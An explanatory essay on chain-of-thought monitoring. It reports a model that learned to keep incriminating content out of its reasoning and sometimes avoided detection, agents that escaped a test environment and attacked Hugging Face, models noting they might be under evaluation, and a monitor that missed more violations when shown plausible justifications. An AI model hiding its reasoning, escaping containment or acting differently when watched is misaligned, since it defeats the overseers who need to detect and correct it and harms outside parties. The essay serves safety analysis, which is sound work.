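OpenAI became less confident about written reasoning during 2026. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought, and presented this as reassuring for safety. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

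OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues drew between necessity and propensity.

OpenAI calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, its "primary lever" against misbehavior. It describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection, and acknowledges that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before a person decides what to do.

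OpenAI tested this system on records of an incident in July, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That is a good result, but the developers knew about the incident when they built the system, and the replay doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed to the alert. An AI policy expert told Kahn that, after the incident, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

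OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better. But if some of the flags depended on incriminating reasoning, a model that behaved the same but wrote less of that reasoning would also receive fewer flags.

Written reasoning can also show when a test poorly predicts behavior in new cases. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real use of OpenAI's coding tool. Good behavior on that test is therefore weaker evidence about behavior in real use. The written suspicions were useful to researchers even though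 they may have been incomplete.

### Do readers trust explanations too much?

Barez and colleagues warn that fluent but unfaithful reasoning will lead people to trust models too much. They do not test this on readers, but they recommend studies that measure how accurate people's decisions are, how well their trust matches the model's reliability, and how many errors they detect.

Measuring only how accurately readers judge a model's answers can miss cases where rationales lead them to accept more wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without rationales, readers accept 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. With rationales, they accept 76 and 12. They judge 84 answers correctly in both cases, but they accept 50% more wrong answers with rationales. Asking people to rate the explanations would not reveal this either, and crowd workers' ratings tend to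 depend on how clearly an explanation gives away the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested something similar with a model as the reader. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

The monitor may have classed the actions as acceptable because the justification was plausible. The extra text might instead have distracted it, or it might have become less likely to flag anything, which comparing false alarms would help to reveal. OpenAI's system card does not explain the result or give the number of records. The monitor and the model that wrote the text also came from the same family and may share blind spots, so a person or another company's model might not make the same mistakes.

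In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that were not apparent from the actions alone. Monitors can keep that benefit by also judging the actions separately and flagging a record if either review finds a problem. On the institute's records, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but it would probably have raised more false alarms.
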